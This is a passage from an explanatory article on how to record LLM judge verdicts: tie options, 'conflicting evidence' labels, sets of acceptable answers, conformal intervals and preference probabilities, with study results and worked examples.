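Grouping probabilities into grades could matter a lot for a decision with a strict threshold. Five equal bands put 0.81 and 0.99 in the same grade, so a developer who acts only above 0.95 would need narrower bands at the ends.

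### What does a tie mean?

People call ties mostly when two systems are close. In the Chatbot Arena votes, the median tie rate for a pair of systems was 11.4%, rising to 21.1% when neither system had a clear lead. LLM judges use ties much less predictably:

- In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 labelled only 4.25% of single-turn comparisons as ties, even though the label included cases where both answers were bad.
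- In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, separate scores tied on 67% of pairs, but GPT-5 nearly always named a winner when asked to compare two responses directly, even though it could call a tie.
- In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, judges comparing search results called ties on about 24% to over 45% of pairs, often when one passage was more relevant. When they did pick a winner, every model was right more than 85% of the time.

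One problem with a tie is that it can mean different things. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) distinguishes three cases. The two answers may be equivalent, so a tie is correct. The difference may be so small that people also hesitate, so a tie is reasonable. Or one answer may be better and the judge has missed the difference.

Instructions meant to remove a bias can also make judges call ties between answers that differ in quality. In one study, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash compared answers with and without citations. When the two versions had the same content, GPT-5.5 still chose the cited one 85.8% of the time on one set of questions. Increasingly firm instructions to ignore citations eventually stopped the judges from choosing worse answers because they had citations. But the instructions also made them call ties between answers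 that reached the same conclusion with different quality of reasoning. Two people had independently agreed on the better answer in 91 of 100 such pairs.

The judges still picked the correct answer at least 93% of the time when the other answer was wrong, so a test of obvious errors would have missed the problem. Splitting the task into two calls, one to remove the citations and one to compare what was left, recovered 96.5% to 100% of the lost distinctions. A probability might also have helped, since a judge can report a number closer to 0.5 and still favor one answer, but Zhao and colleagues tested only A, B and tie.

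Ties also lower measured agreement. In *MindTailor* (2026), pairs of judges gave the same label on 66% to 76% of items when ties counted, and on 82% to 91% of the items where neither judge called a tie. The second range leaves out the closest items, so it isn't evidence for removing the tie option.

Similar tie rates also do not show that two groups understand ties in the same way, because the groups can tie equally often on different pairs. *BayesJudge* (2026) infers a shared understanding from the similar tie rates of experts (15.9%) and crowd workers (13.9%) who rated summaries, but those ties came from converting the ratings into comparisons.

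### When judges can answer "the evidence conflicts"

Separate labels for conflicting and missing evidence can show why there is no winner, which a tie can't. The main experiment in *Cherry-pick Override* tested whether judges use these labels. The judges checked 285 factual claims against evidence that human annotators had already collected, so they couldn't miss one side through poor searching. They could also answer "supports" or "refutes". The benchmark labelled 150 of the claims as conflicting, 35 as lacking evidence and 100 as clearly supported or refuted.

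The main prompt encouraged the judges to answer "conflicting". It listed four situations that called for the label, ruled out "refutes" in those situations, and gave three worked examples, all labelled "conflicting". A second prompt only named and briefly explained the four labels. The table shows how often four judges from 2026 took a side on claims labelled "conflicting", and how often they answered "conflicting" when the evidence pointed one way.

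| Judge | Took a side, detailed prompt | Took a side, plain prompt | Wrongly answered "conflicting", detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29% | 63% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30% | 64% | 5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48% | 63% | 4% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21% | 59% | 18% |

Offering the "conflicting" label was not enough by itself, since all four judges still took a side on about 60% of the conflicting claims under the plain prompt. The detailed instructions helped a lot but also led to some errors. The paper is inconsistent about the direction of these errors, but its figures imply that the detailed prompt increased false "conflicting" answers by 2 to 15 percentage points.

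An older panel of three judges took a side on 88.7% of the conflicting claims when it had no "conflicting" option, and on 18.7% when it had that option and the detailed prompt. Letting a single "conflicting" vote stop the panel from taking a side lowered the rate further, to 10%, but it also lowered accuracy on the one-sided claims from 78% to 67%.

Asking judges to list the evidence on each side before deciding reduced unwarranted verdicts for three of the four newer judges. For GPT-5.6 Terra, it removed 17 unwarranted verdicts but also added 11 false "conflicting" answers.

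The panel rarely confused "conflicting" with "not enough information". It gave the first label to 77% of the conflicting claims and the second to 69% of the claims that lacked evidence. This distinction is useful because a probability of 0.5 could mean either a known division or a lack of knowledge. But the labels describe evidence, and people who want different amounts of detail can prefer different answers even when both answers rest on the same undisputed facts.

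The benchmark's labels may also be unreliable. Two reviewers each labelled 20 of the claims using the same written rules, and they didn't both label any claim as conflicting. The error rates therefore measure disagreement with the benchmark, some of which may be reasonable.

### Why forcing one choice distorts the human data

People can also find more than one answer acceptable. If the form allows only one choice, a rater who would be happy with either A or B has to pick one, and the record then looks the same as if they had rejected the other. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can lead a developer to choose the wrong judge.

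They separate two sources of variation in ratings. One is which answers each person finds acceptable, and the other is how people choose when they accept several. If S is the set of answers a person accepts, the probability of choosing answer *k* is

$$P(k)=\sum_S P(S)\,P(k\mid S)$$

Many combinations of the two produce the same choices. Here are three raters' groups for one pair, with two judges that try to predict them:

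| | Accept only A | Accept only B | Accept both | Chosen by those who accept both | Share choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10% | 10% | 80% | B half the time | 0.50 |
| Judge 1 | 10% | 10% | 80% | B always | 0.90 |
| Judge 2 | 50% | 50% | 0% | – | 0.50 |

A test based on forced choices would favour Judge 2, which reports exactly the right share. But Judge 1 correctly identifies which answers people accept. It errs only when choosing between two acceptable answers, perhaps because it always picks the longer one, so it is better if the developer wants to avoid showing people unacceptable answers.

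A developer collects answer sets by asking raters to mark every option they consider reasonable, then calculates the share who marked each one. These shares can add up to more than 100%. In the table, 90% of people accept A and 90% accept B.

The difference also affects content filters. Suppose 40% of raters choose "toxic" when they can give only one label, and 30% of the other 60% also consider "toxic" reasonable. Then 58% of all raters accept that label. A filter meant to remove any text that at least half of raters find reasonable to call toxic should remove this one, even though most raters chose "not toxic".

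Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks, including factual consistency, fluency and toxicity. Each model rated every item ten times in each format. The models differed widely in how they chose when several labels seemed reasonable. For example, when a judge chose the unfavourable label for a summary's fluency, the probability that it would also accept the favourable one ranged from 0.10 to 0.53 across models.

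Guerdan and colleagues then compared ways of selecting a judge for two uses, filtering content and estimating how common a property is. Judges selected for agreement with forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than those selected with answer sets. However, the original datasets contained only single choices, so the researchers simulated the human answer sets. They tried a range of assumptions, based on how the models behaved, about what else the raters would have accepted. The result shows that forced choices can lead to a bad selection, but not how often they do in practice.

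A developer can correct existing ratings without collecting them all again. In the experiments, having 100 items rated both ways, with a single choice and with a set of acceptable answers, was enough to correct the rest nearly as well as complete answer sets would have. They can also define a tie clearly, such as "choose this if you would be happy with either answer". If the data contain only single choices, comparing the full distributions of human and model ratings works better than comparing only the top labels.

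### What an interval promises

A judge's score can also come with a range based on its past errors. Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, do this with conformal prediction. Its simplest version works as follows:

1. Collect human ratings for *n* items that the judge has scored.
2. Calculate how far the judge's score was from the human rating on each item.
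3. Sort these errors from smallest to largest. For 90% coverage, take the one in position 0.9(n + 1), rounded up.
4. Add and subtract that error from each new score.

With 99 labelled items, the developer takes the 90th smallest error. If that error is 0.8, a score of 3.6 becomes the interval 2.8 to 4.4. Intervals made this way contain the human rating at least 90% of the time if the old and new items are exchangeable. Like the guarantees for accepted verdicts, this guarantee doesn't extend to individual subgroups.

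Sheng and colleagues tested nine more elaborate methods, most of which can give each item an interval of a different width. These are the results for one of the best, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The scale runs from 1 to 5, so an interval can be at most 4 points wide.

| What the judge rated | Average width | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, factual consistency | 0.69 | 90.9% |
| Summaries, fluency | 0.92 | 89.4% |
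| Summaries, relevance | 1.97 | 89.7% |
| Summaries, coherence | 2.62 | 89.6% |
| Reasoning on maths problems | 2.15 | 85.1% |
| Reasoning on everyday situations | 2.96 | 85.9% |

Coverage fell short on the reasoning tasks, which had only about 200 items each. Another method reached 95% coverage on the last task, but its intervals were 3.53 points wide and ruled out almost no ratings. Rounding the interval endpoints to possible ratings improved coverage in every setting.

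A narrow interval doesn't necessarily mean the judge can tell good answers from bad ones. Experts gave about 85% of the summaries in this dataset a 5 for consistency, so even a fixed guess would usually be close. The interval's midpoint can still be more accurate than the judge's own score. For fluency, using the midpoint cut GPT-4o mini's squared error from 3.91 to 0.44, mainly by correcting the judge's overly harsh ratings.

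In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar apply a similar method to summary ratings and propose using the width of the resulting set to estimate how reliable each item's rating is. They report a rank correlation of 0.576.

Neither paper's intervals are for preference shares. A range such as 0.60 to 0.70 would be valuable because its middle would estimate how people divide and its width would show how uncertain that estimate is. But developers would have to calibrate the range against observed shares, which are noisy. With ten raters and a true share of 0.65, the interval would have to run from about 0.40 to 0.90 to contain the observed share 90% of the time, even if the judge's estimate were exactly right. Most of that width would come from having so few raters.

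### Effort and fit

The formats differ in what they ask of raters and in the decisions they support:

| Format | What each rater does | Where it works well |
|---|---|---|
| Tie option | Chooses A, B or a clearly defined tie | Either answer will do when they are close |
| Graded verdict | Chooses a winner and a strength | Rough win rates, or finding strong objections |
| "Conflicting" or "not enough evidence" | Reads the evidence on both sides | Sending factual items for review or further search |
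| Answer set | Marks every acceptable answer | Filtering, or choosing among several good answers |
| Interval | Gives an ordinary rating | Showing how far to trust a score |
| Preference probability | Chooses A or B | Win rates and thresholds that may change |

Preference probabilities require less work from each rater than most of the alternatives, because raters only make ordinary choices, which are then combined into a probability. The developer has to gather enough votes to check and correct the judge. Answer sets require more work from raters, and Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge that marking several options may take more mental effort and raise the cost.

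Readers often find words easier to use than numbers, because a label such as "the evidence conflicts" helps them decide what to do next and 0.5 doesn't. Like a single verdict, a tie or a "divided" label is also enough for a team that always applies the same threshold.

Software can derive verdicts, ties, grades and "divided" labels from stored probabilities, but not sets of acceptable answers. A developer who needs those sets has to ask raters for them directly.
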